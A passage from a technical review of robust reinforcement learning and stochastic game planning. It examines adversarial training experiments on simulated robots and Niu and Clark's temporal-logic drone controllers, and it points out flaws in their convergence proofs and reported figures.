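1. The simulated robot executes an input from the actor or the adversary (or a mix of both, in the noisy model), usually with some random noise for exploration, and the program stores the outcome.
2. The program adjusts the critic to bring $Q(s,u)$ closer to the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the probabilistic model, with actor $\mu$ and adversary $\tau$, that estimate is $(1-\alpha)Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha Q(s',\tau(s'))$.
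3. The program adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, and after $N$ such adjustments it adjusts the adversary once to lower it.

This imitates an exact algorithm that Tessler and colleagues prove correct for the probabilistic model with finitely many states. In each round, the exact algorithm finds the controller's best response to the current adversary, then moves the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$.

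The proof doesn't apply to the neural networks. Training by small adjustments may settle on a poor pair of policies or never settle, and Tessler and colleagues call their method a heuristic. *Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the noisy model to public health policy, with people who break lockdown rules as the disturbance, and likewise states that no theoretical bounds exist once neural networks are involved. In the noisy model, the actor is also limited to a pure policy, although the best policy may be randomised.

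The critic's estimate is also not a guaranteed lower bound on the reward, because the planner can check the Bellman residual only in the states that the robot visits. With a table, it could check every state. Testing against a trained attacker doesn't guarantee a lower bound either, because a better attacker may reduce the reward further.

### The 2019 experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested their method on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They chose the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where they tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four values of $N$ from 2 to 20, and three kinds of exploration noise. They trained each configuration five times and ran each final policy for 100 episodes with robot masses not used in training.

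The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could change its performance radically. The experiments on the other robots used $\alpha=0.1$ for both versions. The probabilistic version adjusted the actor ten times for each adjustment of the adversary, and the noisy version adjusted it once.

Tessler and colleagues then replaced the policy's input with random noise at various probabilities, and separately varied the robot's mass. On most robots, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG, even without noise. The exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG. They suggest that the settings from Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the controller to learn to balance.

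These tests show that training with an adversary helps against random faults and inaccurate models. They provide little evidence about the guaranteed reward, because no test used an adversary that chose the most harmful input.

In the probabilistic game, giving the adversary more updates than the actor made the policy worse. This contradicts the theory, under which it shouldn't matter which player optimises more fully between the other's updates. The policy may have been worse because the actor got fewer updates in the same training time.

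Tessler and colleagues also tried using the adversary only in the calculations, not in the simulated runs. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version also needed the adversary's disturbances during the runs.

### Training against the best response

Nie and colleagues' 2025 method has no adversary network. Instead, they train a second critic that assumes the worst added vector $\delta$, with each component limited to $\varepsilon$, at every future step. For a pure policy $\mu$, its target is

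$$r(s,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\mu(s')+\delta\big)\Big].$$

The exact version of the algorithm evaluates each policy against the adversary's full best response and then improves the policy, as Hoffman and Karp's method does. Nie and colleagues prove that this version converges. The neural version searches for the worst $\delta$ with 15 to 20 small gradient steps, so it may miss the worst value.

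The neural version also has a different objective, which is to maximise $\omega$ times the ordinary critic's estimate plus $1-\omega$ times the adversarial critic's, with $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a perfect solution would not be the max-min policy, because it would give up some worst-case reward for a better result without an attack. When the actor's updates for the two goals conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

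The table gives average scores per episode for methods based on TD3, an improved form of DDPG. Each cell has the score without an attack, then the score under the strongest attack tested. Nie and colleagues created that attack by training a new adversarial critic against each finished policy. All inputs run from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.2 is a tenth of the full range. For the 2019 methods, each score is the better of the scores for the probabilistic and noisy versions.

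| Robot and attack limit ε | TD3 | TD3 with random noise in training | 2019 methods | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.15 | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d, 0.2 | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper, 0.2 | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.2 | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

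The new method has the best score in every row, with and without an attack. The strongest attack still removes more than half of its score on Ant and about three quarters on the other robots. Its lead under that attack is uncertain in places. On HalfCheetah it beats plain TD3 by 287 points, but the reported margins of error are over 400 for both methods. On Ant the lead is more than 2,000 points, well outside the margins.

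The gains are larger against a weaker attack, which picks the $\delta$ that is worst according to an ordinary critic's estimates and so doesn't account for the attacker's later moves. Under that attack, the new method scores 4006 on Walker2d, compared with 1938 for TD3.

Nie and colleagues also applied the idea to PPO, an algorithm that trains randomised policies. On Hopper, this raised the score under the strongest attack from 1473 to 2575, and the score without an attack from 3180 to 3413. In the theory, the adversary picks $\delta$ before the policy draws its input, but in training, the policy update uses the worst $\delta$ for the input already drawn. Training therefore prepares the controller for a stronger adversary than the one in the theory.

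The next table shows how the scores on Walker2d fall as the attacker's limit rises. The robust policy trained with a limit of 0.2.

| Attack limit ε | TD3 | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3953 | 4725 |
| 0.1 | 2492 | 4099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

At a limit of 0.1, the robust policy keeps 87% of its score, compared with 63% for TD3. At the limit it was trained for, the robust policy keeps only 25%.

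The choice between the ledge and the belt reappears in the policies learned for a simple maze. To save time, the TD3 policy steers a ball close to the walls, where a small disturbance can cause a collision. The robust policy keeps the ball further away.

Training takes longer, mostly because of the search for $\delta$. On Walker2d, the same number of steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9. Without an attack, the new method matched TD3's score in about half as many steps, which took 2.7 hours.

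### Weaker adversaries in training

More recent work often limits the adversary during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestricted adversary keeps knocking a walking robot over, so the controller rarely practises walking. Their adversary applies outside forces to the robot rather than overriding its inputs, but overrides could cause the same problem.

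Wu and colleagues add a penalty to the adversary's reward when the robot is already close to falling. If the controller's reward is $r$ and the danger of the current state is $R(s)\ge0$, the adversary receives $-(r+R(s))$. The adversary then pushes less hard when the robot is unstable and harder when it is steady. This makes the training game general-sum, so its solution need not be the controller's max-min policy. Wu and colleagues also discourage disagreement between the method's two critics, because the method uses the lower of their two estimates and disagreement makes that estimate too low.

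They tested each finished policy against a newly trained adversary, with five training runs per method. Their policy scored 300 on a walking task, compared with 254 for QARL, the earlier method they build on. The scores were 310 and 293 on a running task, and 190 and 145 on a hopping task. None of these differences is larger than the spread between runs, which on the hopping task is about as large as the score itself. A fourth task, balancing a pole, barely distinguishes the methods, since both scored about 498 under attack, as did ordinary training without an attack.

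*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related approach for attacks on the controller's observations. It adjusts the attack's strength to the situation so that the task always remains solvable, and reports better results than training with fixed or random strengths.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains a policy on undisturbed data and then continues training it under disturbed inputs. It computes the disturbances once, from the first-stage policy, so they are not a best response to the final policy. A new attacker might find weaknesses that this training never exposed.

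For drones, *ASGARD* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning against a learned attacker reduces the attacks' success but doesn't eliminate it. Its own system is designed to correct corrupted inputs during flight.

### The cost of robustness

The max-min policy gives up some reward if no attack comes. In the example with the ledge and the belt, an operator who plans for $\alpha=0.1$ chooses the belt, which yields 0.093 less than the ledge if there are no overrides. An operator who plans for no overrides chooses the ledge, which yields 0.088 less than the belt if $\alpha=0.1$. If those were the only two possibilities, an operator who wanted the highest average reward would choose the belt only when the chance of an attack exceeded 51%, whereas the max-min policy chooses the belt however unlikely an attack is.

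Without an attack, no robust policy can beat the best ordinary one, so the gains in the experiments must mean that ordinary training did not find the best policy. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, keeping the policy from relying too closely on the details of its training conditions. The adversary also makes the robot explore. On Hopper, the probabilistic version beat DDPG even without added exploration noise.

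Nie and colleagues' results partly support such explanations. On HalfCheetah, adding random noise during training raised TD3's attack-free score from 9745 to 11167, about 60% of the gain from their full method, but it lowered the score on the other three robots. The rule for conflicting adjustments also matters. Without it, their method's attack-free lead over TD3 shrinks from 680 points to 39 on Ant, and on Hopper the method scores 82 points below TD3.

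Robustness can also come with almost no loss of reward. When Lutter and colleagues compared ordinary and robust policies for swinging up a pendulum, they all earned nearly the same reward on the undisturbed model. The robust policy used larger motor forces when the pendulum strayed from its best path.

The 2019 methods lost much more performance in Nie and colleagues' tests. Without an attack, they scored 87% lower than TD3 on Ant and 85% lower on HalfCheetah, but only 9% lower on Hopper. Nie and colleagues used the settings recommended in the 2019 paper, which Tessler and colleagues had chosen using Hopper. The large losses may therefore come partly from poor settings and partly from comparing a method built on DDPG with the stronger TD3.

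In Nie and colleagues' method, the weight $\omega$ controls the trade-off. A weight of 0.6 worked better against weak disturbances such as random noise, and 0.4 worked better against the strongest attack.

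## Maximising the chance of completing a task under attack

Rewards that add up step by step work well for teaching a robot to walk fast, but they are awkward for describing a task with several ordered steps. Suppose a drone must deliver packages to three addresses in a fixed order, then fly home and stay there, without ever hitting an obstacle. Its position doesn't show which packages it has already delivered, so no reward based on position alone can describe the task. Niu and Clark write such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL) and look for the policy that maximises the worst-case probability of completing them.

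### A delivery task as a formula

LTL starts from simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as "home" for "the drone is at home". It combines them with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and operators that refer to time. $\Box A$ means "always A", so A holds now and at every later step. $\Diamond A$ means "eventually A", so A holds now or at some later step. There are also operators for "next" and "until". The delivery task is

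$$\varphi = \text{home}\wedge\Diamond\big(\text{dest1}\wedge\Diamond(\text{dest2}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{dest3})\big)\wedge\Diamond\Box\,\text{home}\wedge\Box\neg\text{obstacle}.$$

The nested brackets fix the order of the deliveries. $\Diamond\Box\,\text{home}$ means that from some step on, the drone stays at home. Reversing the two symbols gives $\Box\Diamond\,\text{home}$, which only requires the drone to return home again and again, as on a patrol.

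Every endless flight either satisfies $\varphi$ or doesn't, so each pair of policies gives a probability of success. The controller's problem is

$$\max_\mu\,\min_\tau\;\Pr\nolimits^{\mu\tau}(\varphi).$$

### Tracking progress with an automaton

A planner can't apply value iteration to a formula directly, because success depends on the whole flight. It first turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each new state and remembers how far the task has got. Five automaton states are enough for the delivery task:

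| Automaton state | Progress | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing delivered | to 1 at dest1 |
| 1 | One package delivered | to 2 at dest2 |
| 2 | Two packages delivered | to 3 at dest3 |
| 3 | All delivered, drone away from home | to 4 at home |
| 4 | All delivered, drone at home | to 3 on leaving home |

A run ends in failure if the drone hits an obstacle. Otherwise, it succeeds if the automaton eventually stays in state 4. Niu and Clark use deterministic Rabin automata, which express such conditions with pairs of sets of states $(L,K)$. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits $L$ only finitely often and $K$ infinitely often. The delivery task needs one pair, with $L=\{3\}$ and $K=\{4\}$. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this type.

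The planner then combines the game and the automaton into a product game. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of a game state and an automaton state, and its transition probabilities are

$$Pr\big((s,q),u_C,u_A,(s',q')\big)=Pr(s,u_C,u_A,s')$$

if the labels of $s'$ take the automaton from $q$ to $q'$, and zero otherwise. A stationary policy in the product game can send the drone east from a cell before the first delivery and west from the same cell afterwards. In the original game this is a policy with memory, and the automaton state is all that the controller has to remember.

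### Components that the controller can hold

The next step is to find the states from which the controller can secure the task with probability 1. Niu and Clark look for sets of states in which the controller can remain forever. Such a component consists of a set $C$ and, for each state in $C$, a list of permitted commands. It has to meet three conditions:

- No permitted command can take the game out of $C$, whatever the adversary does.
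- The graph of possible moves is strongly connected, so a path leads from every state in $C$ to every other.
- For some pair $(L,K)$, the set $C$ contains no state of $L$ and every state of $K$.

The algorithm starts with the whole product game and splits it into strongly connected components. It deletes every command that some adversary action could turn into a move out of the component, then every state that has no commands left, then every command that could lead to a deleted state. For example, if the adversary can push the drone from a certain cell into an obstacle whatever the controller sends, the algorithm deletes that cell and any commands in neighbouring cells that might lead there. It repeats this until nothing changes, then checks the remaining components against the pairs $(L,K)$.

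### A component that the adversary can stall

These conditions are not enough, because a path in the graph may exist only if the adversary cooperates. Suppose a drone has to visit a charging pad repeatedly. It has two states, *field* and *pad*, and always returns from the pad to the field. In the field, its controller always commands it to go to the pad, and the adversary either lets the command through or blocks it.

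The graph has moves from field to pad and back, so it is strongly connected. Play never leaves these two states. With $L$ empty and $K=\{\text{pad}\}$, the component passes every test, and the planner would calculate that success is certain from both states. But an adversary who blocks every command keeps the drone in the field forever, so the true probability of success is 0.

The component must also give the controller a chance of reaching $K$ that the adversary cannot remove. Niu and Clark's earlier conference paper includes this condition for tasks that combine visiting a set infinitely often with avoiding unsafe states. Its algorithm builds a set $T$ by adding each state where, for *every* adversary action, at least one permitted command has a positive probability of leading to $K$ or to a state already in $T$. It then deletes the states that never qualify and starts again with the rest.

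The field fails this test because no command makes progress against blocking. The robot that advances when both players' choices match would pass, because *move* works against *move* and *stay* works against *stay*. The controller doesn't need one command that works against both. If it gives every permitted command a positive probability, its chance of making progress at each step is at least some fixed $p > 0$. In a component of $n$ states, it therefore reaches $K$ within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. Since it can keep trying forever, it visits $K$ infinitely often with probability 1.

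The 2019 article allows any probabilities over the permitted commands inside a component. This is also too permissive, since a drone that always chose a permitted "stay" command would never patrol.

In other respects the article's definition is too strict. The product game contains impossible pairs, such as a drone at dest1 with the automaton in state 4, "at home". No move leads to such a pair, so no component can contain every state of $K$, as the definition requires, and the delivery task would fail the test. A component needs to contain only one state of $K$. The planner should also remove the states of $L$ before it looks for components. Otherwise a drone that can leave home and return puts states 3 and 4 in the same component, and the algorithm rejects that component because of state 3. The program behind the drone study presumably used a looser test than the article's, because it found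 high probabilities of success.

Testing one pair $(L,K)$ at a time can still miss states that are secure. Suppose the drone with the pad has the task $\Box\Diamond\,\text{pad}\vee\Diamond\Box\,\text{field}$, "visit the pad again and again, or eventually stay in the field". Every possible flight satisfies this, but the controller can't secure either half alone, because the adversary decides which one comes true. The planner therefore has to test the whole condition at once. *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives an algorithm that does this for stationary randomised policies. It uses parity objectives, in which each state has a number and success depends on which numbers recur forever. These objectives can express every LTL task. The algorithm's running time grows as $n^{2d+3}$, where $n$ is the size of the game and the states carry $2d$ different numbers.

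### Replacing the task with a target

Let $E$ be the set of states from which the controller can secure the task with probability 1. Niu and Clark replace the task with the objective of reaching $E$. They state that for every stationary controller policy, the worst-case probability of completing the task equals the worst-case probability of reaching $E$.

A controller that reaches $E$ with probability at least $p$, and then switches to a policy that secures the task, succeeds with probability at least $p$. The highest achievable probability of success may be greater than that of reaching $E$, because the adversary may be able to keep the drone out of $E$ only by letting it complete the task elsewhere.

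Suppose a drone is on a pad and has to be at a pad again and again. The adversary can leave it alone or push it. A push sends it with probability 1/2 to a sheltered pad, where nobody can disturb it, and with probability 1/2 into a pit. If the adversary never pushes, the drone stays on its pad and succeeds. Pushing is the adversary's best strategy, so the true probability of success is 1/2. However, the only state in $E$ is the sheltered pad, and an adversary who never pushes keeps the drone from reaching it, so the reachability problem has value 0.

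Niu and Clark assume in their proof that the adversary policy that minimises the chance of success also minimises the chance of reaching $E$, but here the two policies are different. Because of this error, a controller that could choose between this pad and a route that reaches shelter with probability 0.3 would take the route, although the pad guarantees a probability of 0.5.

The two problems agree when the drone can succeed only by entering $E$. This is true of tasks that end, such as "deliver three packages without hitting an obstacle", because the last delivery completes the task. For a task that goes on forever, the reachability value is a lower bound if the planner has computed $E$ correctly, but the policy may not be the best one.

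An exact method for patrols runs one value iteration inside another. The outer iteration starts by assuming that every visit to a pad is worth 1. The inner iteration computes the best guaranteed result under that assumption, and the outer iteration then lowers the worth of a visit to match. For the drone on its pad, the worth of a visit falls from 1 to 1/2 and stays there. According to Chatterjee, all the work on concurrent parity games relies on formulas that describe such nested iterations.

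### Value iteration from zero

Niu and Clark solve the reachability problem by setting $v(s)=1$ for states in $E$ and $v(s)=0$ for all others. They then repeatedly update every state outside $E$:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_{x}\min_{a}\sum_{u}x(u)\sum_{s'}Pr(s,u,a,s')\,v(s').$$

This is the update for discounted games without the rewards and the discount. Each state still requires one linear program, which gives the controller's mixture $x$. After $k$ updates, $v(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching $E$ within $k$ steps that the controller can guarantee. The estimates therefore never fall and never exceed the true value. For the matching robot they are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1.

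The estimates converge because they rise and cannot exceed 1. Without a discount, the update is no longer a contraction, so the equation may have other solutions, and a small change in the last iteration doesn't prove that the estimate is close to the true value.

To limit the number of rounds, Niu and Clark propose raising an estimate only when the new figure is more than $1+\epsilon$ times the old one. If $v_{\min}$ is the smallest positive estimate that occurs, a game with $n$ states then needs at most

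$$n\,\frac{\log(1/v_{\min})}{\log(1+\epsilon)}$$

rounds. With 2,000 states, $v_{\min}=0.001$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is about 1.4 million. The planner doesn't know $v_{\min}$ in advance, and it can be far smaller than this.

### What stationary policies can cost

Niu and Clark consider only stationary policies in the product game. If the task eventually ends, this restriction makes almost no difference, because Everett's theorem provides stationary policies that are within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the value. But Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2022) give a small example in *Playing (Almost-)Optimally in Concurrent Büchi and co-Büchi Games* showing that, for a task that never ends, the restriction can reduce the guaranteed probability of success to zero.

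In concrete terms, a robot has to cross a yard again and again while an adversary holds a single snowball for each crossing:

| | Adversary waits | Adversary throws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hides | both choose again | robot crosses |
| Robot runs | robot crosses | robot is out forever |

A robot that always hides never crosses if the adversary always waits, and one that runs with some fixed probability $r>0$ will eventually be eliminated if the adversary always throws. Every stationary policy therefore has a worst-case probability of crossing of 0.

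The robot can run with probability 0.05 at each step until its first crossing, then 0.025 until its second, halving the probability after each crossing. It still crosses eventually whenever the adversary only waits. Its risk of being hit before the next crossing is at most the current probability of running, so its total risk is at most $0.05+0.025+\dots=0.1$ and it succeeds with probability at least 0.9. Smaller starting probabilities bring this arbitrarily close to 1, so the value of the game is 1, but the robot has to keep an unbounded count of its crossings.

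Real controllers have limited storage. Chatterjee shows that if a controller with finite memory can succeed with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, then so can a stationary randomised controller, which needs no memory. The result doesn't cover how much memory might help when the best guarantee is lower, say 0.6.

The problem does not arise if the adversary sees each command before acting, because the game is then turn-based. Bordais and colleagues note that pure stationary policies are optimal for all parity objectives in turn-based games.

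### The delivery drone

Niu and Clark tested their method in simulation on the delivery task. The drone flies over a grid of 400 cells with nine obstacles. In each direction, the controller can send an input of up to 0.3, the adversary can add up to 0.2, and a random disturbance adds up to 0.05. Together, the strongest attack and disturbance can cut the effect of a full-strength command to a sixth, but they cannot cancel it.

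The product game has 2,000 states, five for each cell, and 41,700 transitions. On a laptop, building the product took 80 seconds and computing the policy took 45. Estimating the transition probabilities by sampling took much longer, 890 seconds.

The table compares the robust policy with one computed as if there were no adversary. Each row gives the probability of completing the task from one of eight cells where the corridors between the obstacles cross.

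| Starting cell | Robust policy | Policy that ignores the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 8) | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| (8, 8) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| (13, 8) | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| (14, 8) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| (7, 13) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| (8, 13) | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| (13, 13) | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| (14, 13) | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Niu and Clark report an average improvement of 90.87%, which is the mean of the eight percentage gains. The 188% gain in cell (14, 8), which has the weakest baseline, raises this mean. The average probability of success rises from 0.37 to 0.65, an increase of 78%.

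Cells (7, 8) and (13, 13) have the same results to four decimal places under both policies, as do cells (8, 8) and (14, 13). The results match even though the cells lie in different places and the drone has to visit the addresses in a fixed order, and the article doesn't explain why. Niu and Clark label the starting cell as "home", and the task ends with the drone staying at home, so changing the starting cell also changes where the drone has to finish.

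The article doesn't define the attack on the baseline. In the conference paper, which uses a 25-cell grid, each policy faces the adversary's optimal reply to it. If the article does the same, a correctly computed robust policy must score at least as well as the baseline, because it maximises the worst-case probability of completing the task among stationary policies in this game. The study shows that the advantage is large in one game.

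The comparison includes no robust pure policy, so it doesn't show whether the policy needs to randomise. It also lacks a baseline that treats the attack as random noise, which might recover part of the advantage with less computation. The table has no results without an attack, so it is unknown how much, if anything, the robust policy lowers the chance of completing the task when there is no attack. All the probabilities are for the finite game, and the study doesn't check them against many simulated flights in continuous space.

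### Fewest violations per patrol

If the adversary has some chance of pushing the drone into an obstacle on every round of an endless patrol, the drone will eventually collide with probability 1. Every policy then has a worst-case probability of 0 of completing the patrol safely, so the method above cannot distinguish policies that rarely risk a collision from those that often do.

For this case Niu and Clark divide the task into two parts, $\varphi=\varphi_1\wedge\psi$, and allow the drone to violate the second. In their example, $\varphi_1$ requires the drone to visit three places in order, again and again, and $\psi$ requires it never to be in an obstacle. Among the policies that maximise the probability of $\varphi_1$, the controller looks for the one with the fewest violations of $\psi$ per round. Let $g(s)$ be a fixed cost if $s$ violates $\psi$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $c_N$ be the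 total cost up to step $N$, and $m_N$ the number of rounds the drone has completed by then. The controller minimises the worst-case value of

$$J=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c_N/m_N\,\big|\,\varphi_1\big].$$

The policy has two parts. Outside the accepting components, the drone follows the policy that maximises its chance of reaching one. Inside, it follows a policy that minimises the cost per round. Costs incurred before the drone enters a component do not affect the objective, because a finite cost adds nothing to an average over infinitely many rounds. When two components are equally easy to reach, the objective also does not make the first policy favour the one with the lower cost.

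The article counts a round each time the drone visits an accepting state. Every state inside a component is accepting, so under a literal reading each step would complete a round. The example makes clear that a round is meant to count when the drone has visited all three places. The controller must also be able to complete rounds whatever the adversary does. If the adversary can hold the drone in the field forever, $m_N$ stops growing and the average cost per round has no useful meaning.

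For a fixed pair of policies, $J$ satisfies a system of linear equations. In rearranged form, they are

$$h(s)=g(s)-J\,p(s)+\sum_{s'}P^{\mu\tau}(s,s')\,h(s'),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the next step completes a round and $h(s)$ measures how costly it is to start from $s$ rather than from another state. Each step adds its violation cost, and each completed round earns a credit of $J$. At the right value of $J$ the costs and credits balance in the long run, so $J$ is the average cost per step divided by the average number of rounds per step.

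Niu and Clark find the policy by policy iteration. They start with uniform mixtures for both players and repeat two steps:

1. Solve the linear equations for the current pair of policies, which gives $J$ and $h$.
2. In each state, fill in a table with the right-hand side of the equation for every pair of actions, and choose the controller's mixture that minimises the worst-case cost.

They again consider only stationary policies. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) finds a limit for long-run averages similar to the one in the snowball game. A controller may need infinite memory to achieve an average payoff of exactly 1 with probability 1. Stationary policies are enough to achieve $1-\epsilon$, but some of their probabilities may have to be doubly exponentially small in the number of states.

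### Whether the policy iteration stops

Niu and Clark's printed algorithm updates the controller's policy but gives no rule for updating the adversary's. Their proof defines the adversary's policy in each round as the worst case against the controller's current policy, which is the full best response, as in Hoffman and Karp's method. A programmer working from the printed steps might instead take the adversary's mixture from the tables, which would give only a one-step reply. The proof doesn't cover that version, and one-step replies make Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method cycle forever in van der Wal's discounted game.

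The theorem also states that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. The proof shows that each round improves the policy until no improvement is possible. This is enough to prove that the algorithm stops for pure policies, because there are only finitely many and the algorithm never returns to a worse one. But there are infinitely many randomised policies, so the policy can keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

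The game in which a drone has one command to send and an adversary can jam once shows that this can happen. Suppose each round of a patrol contains one such contest. The round fails if the adversary jams the command. If neither player acts, it fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise they choose again. A failed round costs one violation. The lowest cost per round that the controller can guarantee is then

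$$J=1-\frac{1-\sqrt{0.1}}{0.9}\approx0.24,$$

which is irrational. But an algorithm that starts from uniform mixtures only ever solves linear equations and linear programs with rational numbers, so every cost it computes is rational. It can approach the optimal cost but never reach it. In practice the planner should stop when the improvement is small.

### The patrolling drone

The second drone study uses the same grid and a cost of 20 for each violation. The product game has 1,600 states and 26,688 transitions, and computing the policy took 36 seconds. The robust policy had an average cost of 23.90 per round, 41% lower than the 40.52 for a policy that ignores the adversary, although the article gives the reduction as 28.67%.

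The robust policy stays further from the obstacles and uses more control effort than the baseline, which ignores the adversary. In rounds 2 to 6 of the computation, its cost was higher than the baseline's, which Niu and Clark attribute to the lack of any guarantee for intermediate policies. If the computation had been stopped in those rounds, the baseline would have been the better choice.

Each violation adds 20 to the cost, so a cost of 23.90 means the drone spends about 1.2 steps per round inside an obstacle, compared with 2.0 for the baseline. In the model, the drone keeps flying afterwards. This is reasonable if an "obstacle" is a restricted zone, but if it is a building, the drone would crash before finishing its first round.

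## Why the computed policy can fall short of the optimal value

Niu and Clark's value iteration for reaching a target has no discount, so the error bounds for discounted games don't apply to it. The estimates still converge to the true values, but a planner may stop iterating far too early without detecting it, and even exact values can produce a policy that guarantees nothing.

### An equation with many solutions

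For a reachability objective, the true values satisfy

$$v(s)=\max_x\min_a\sum_u x(u)\sum_{s'}Pr(s,u,a,s')\,v(s').$$

As written, this equation has infinitely many solutions, although Niu and Clark state in a lemma that it has exactly one. If $v$ equals a constant $c$ in every state, the expected value of the next state is $c$ whatever the players do, so both sides equal $c$. For example, the equation would hold if the drone's chance of success were 0 in every state, or 0.3, or 1.

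Their proof takes two optimal policies with values $v$ and $v'$. It fixes the policy with value $v'$, applies the corresponding update to $v$ repeatedly, and assumes that the result converges to $v'$. Discounting would guarantee this from any starting point, but without it the update leaves a constant estimate unchanged, so the iteration may never reach $v'$.

An obvious repair is to fix the known values, which are 1 in the target and 0 in every state from which the adversary can keep the controller out of the target forever. This rules out the constant solutions, but others can remain. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives essentially this example: a robot behind a wall has to get home across an icy yard, and an adversary has a single snowball.

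| | Adversary waits | Adversary throws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hides | both choose again | robot gets home |
| Robot runs | home, out, or still behind the wall, each with probability 1/3 | robot is out forever |

Let $v$ be the estimate for the robot behind the wall. Against an adversary who waits, hiding is worth $v$ and running is worth $(1+v)/3$. If $v$ is at least 1/2, running is no better than hiding against an adversary who waits, and worse against one who throws. Hiding is then a best choice and the value of the table is $v$, so every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the equation.

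The true value is 1/2. If the adversary always waits, the robot can get home only by running, and a run is equally likely to succeed or fail. The robot can also guarantee 1/2 by running with probability 1/4 at every step. With this policy, it succeeds with probability 1/2 if the adversary never throws, and if the adversary does throw, the robot's probability of success from that step is 3/4. The policy therefore attains 1/2, contrary to Grobelna and colleagues' statement that no policy does so in this game.

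Value iteration still converges to the right solution if it starts from zero. Let $w$ be any non-negative solution that equals 1 in the target. The first estimate is at most $w$ everywhere, and an update never reverses the order of two estimates, so no later estimate exceeds $w$. The limit is therefore the smallest such solution. It is also the true value, because the estimate after $k$ updates is the value of the game when the controller has only $k$ steps. Hansen and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Mertens and Neyman, these values converge to the value of the game with no step limit. Niu and Clark's algorithm starts from zero, so its estimates converge to the true values even though the lemma is wrong.

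### Hide-or-Run

Without the ice, a run always succeeds if the adversary waits. This is a well-known game called Hide-or-Run, and it is a single crossing of the yard that the robot in the previous section had to cross again and again. With $v$ as the estimate for the robot behind the wall, its table is:

| | Adversary waits | Adversary throws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hides | v | 1 |
| Robot runs | 1 | 0 |

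If the robot runs with probability $r$, it gets $(1-r)v+r$ against an adversary who waits and $1-r$ against one who throws. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, which gives

$$r=\frac{1-v}{2-v}\qquad\text{and the update}\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{1}{2-v}.$$

Starting from 0, the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After $k$ updates the estimate is $k/(k+1)$, which converges to 1. The equation $v=1/(2-v)$ is equivalent to $(v-1)^2=0$, so 1 is its only solution.

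As in the repeated game, the robot can guarantee a value arbitrarily close to 1. For a single crossing, it can run with the same small probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, which guarantees $1-\varepsilon$.

No policy guarantees a value of exactly 1, even if it uses the whole history of play. An adversary that knows the policy can wait until the first step at which the robot would run with positive probability $p$, then throw, and the robot is out with probability $p$. If there is no such step, the robot hides forever, and the adversary can keep the value at 0 by always waiting.

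The controller may have no optimal policy, but according to Hansen and colleagues, the adversary in a reachability game always has an exactly optimal one. Niu and Clark give a proof that their algorithm converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium, which by their definition includes an optimal policy for the controller. Hide-or-Run has no such policy, and therefore no such equilibrium. In that game, the estimates converge to the value of the game, but the policies cannot converge to an optimal one.

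### Perfect values and a worthless policy

To get a policy, Niu and Clark fill in each state's table with the final values and choose the best mixture. In Hide-or-Run, this works for every estimate below 1 but fails for the exact value, 1.

| Estimate in the table | Probability of running | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 9/10 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
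| 999/1000 | 1/1001 | 1000/1001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $v=1$, hiding is worth 1 whatever the adversary does, so the best mixture is to hide every time. That value assumes the robot gets home later, but a robot that follows this policy never leaves the wall unless the adversary throws. Rounding an estimate of 0.99999999 up to 1 would therefore turn a nearly optimal policy into one that guarantees nothing. This cannot happen with discounting, because a policy computed from exact values is then optimal.

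The same problem can occur without an adversary. Suppose a robot is next to its target and can either move there or stay. After one update, the robot's position has value 1, and at the next update, moving and staying both appear to have value 1. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of staying, the robot never moves.

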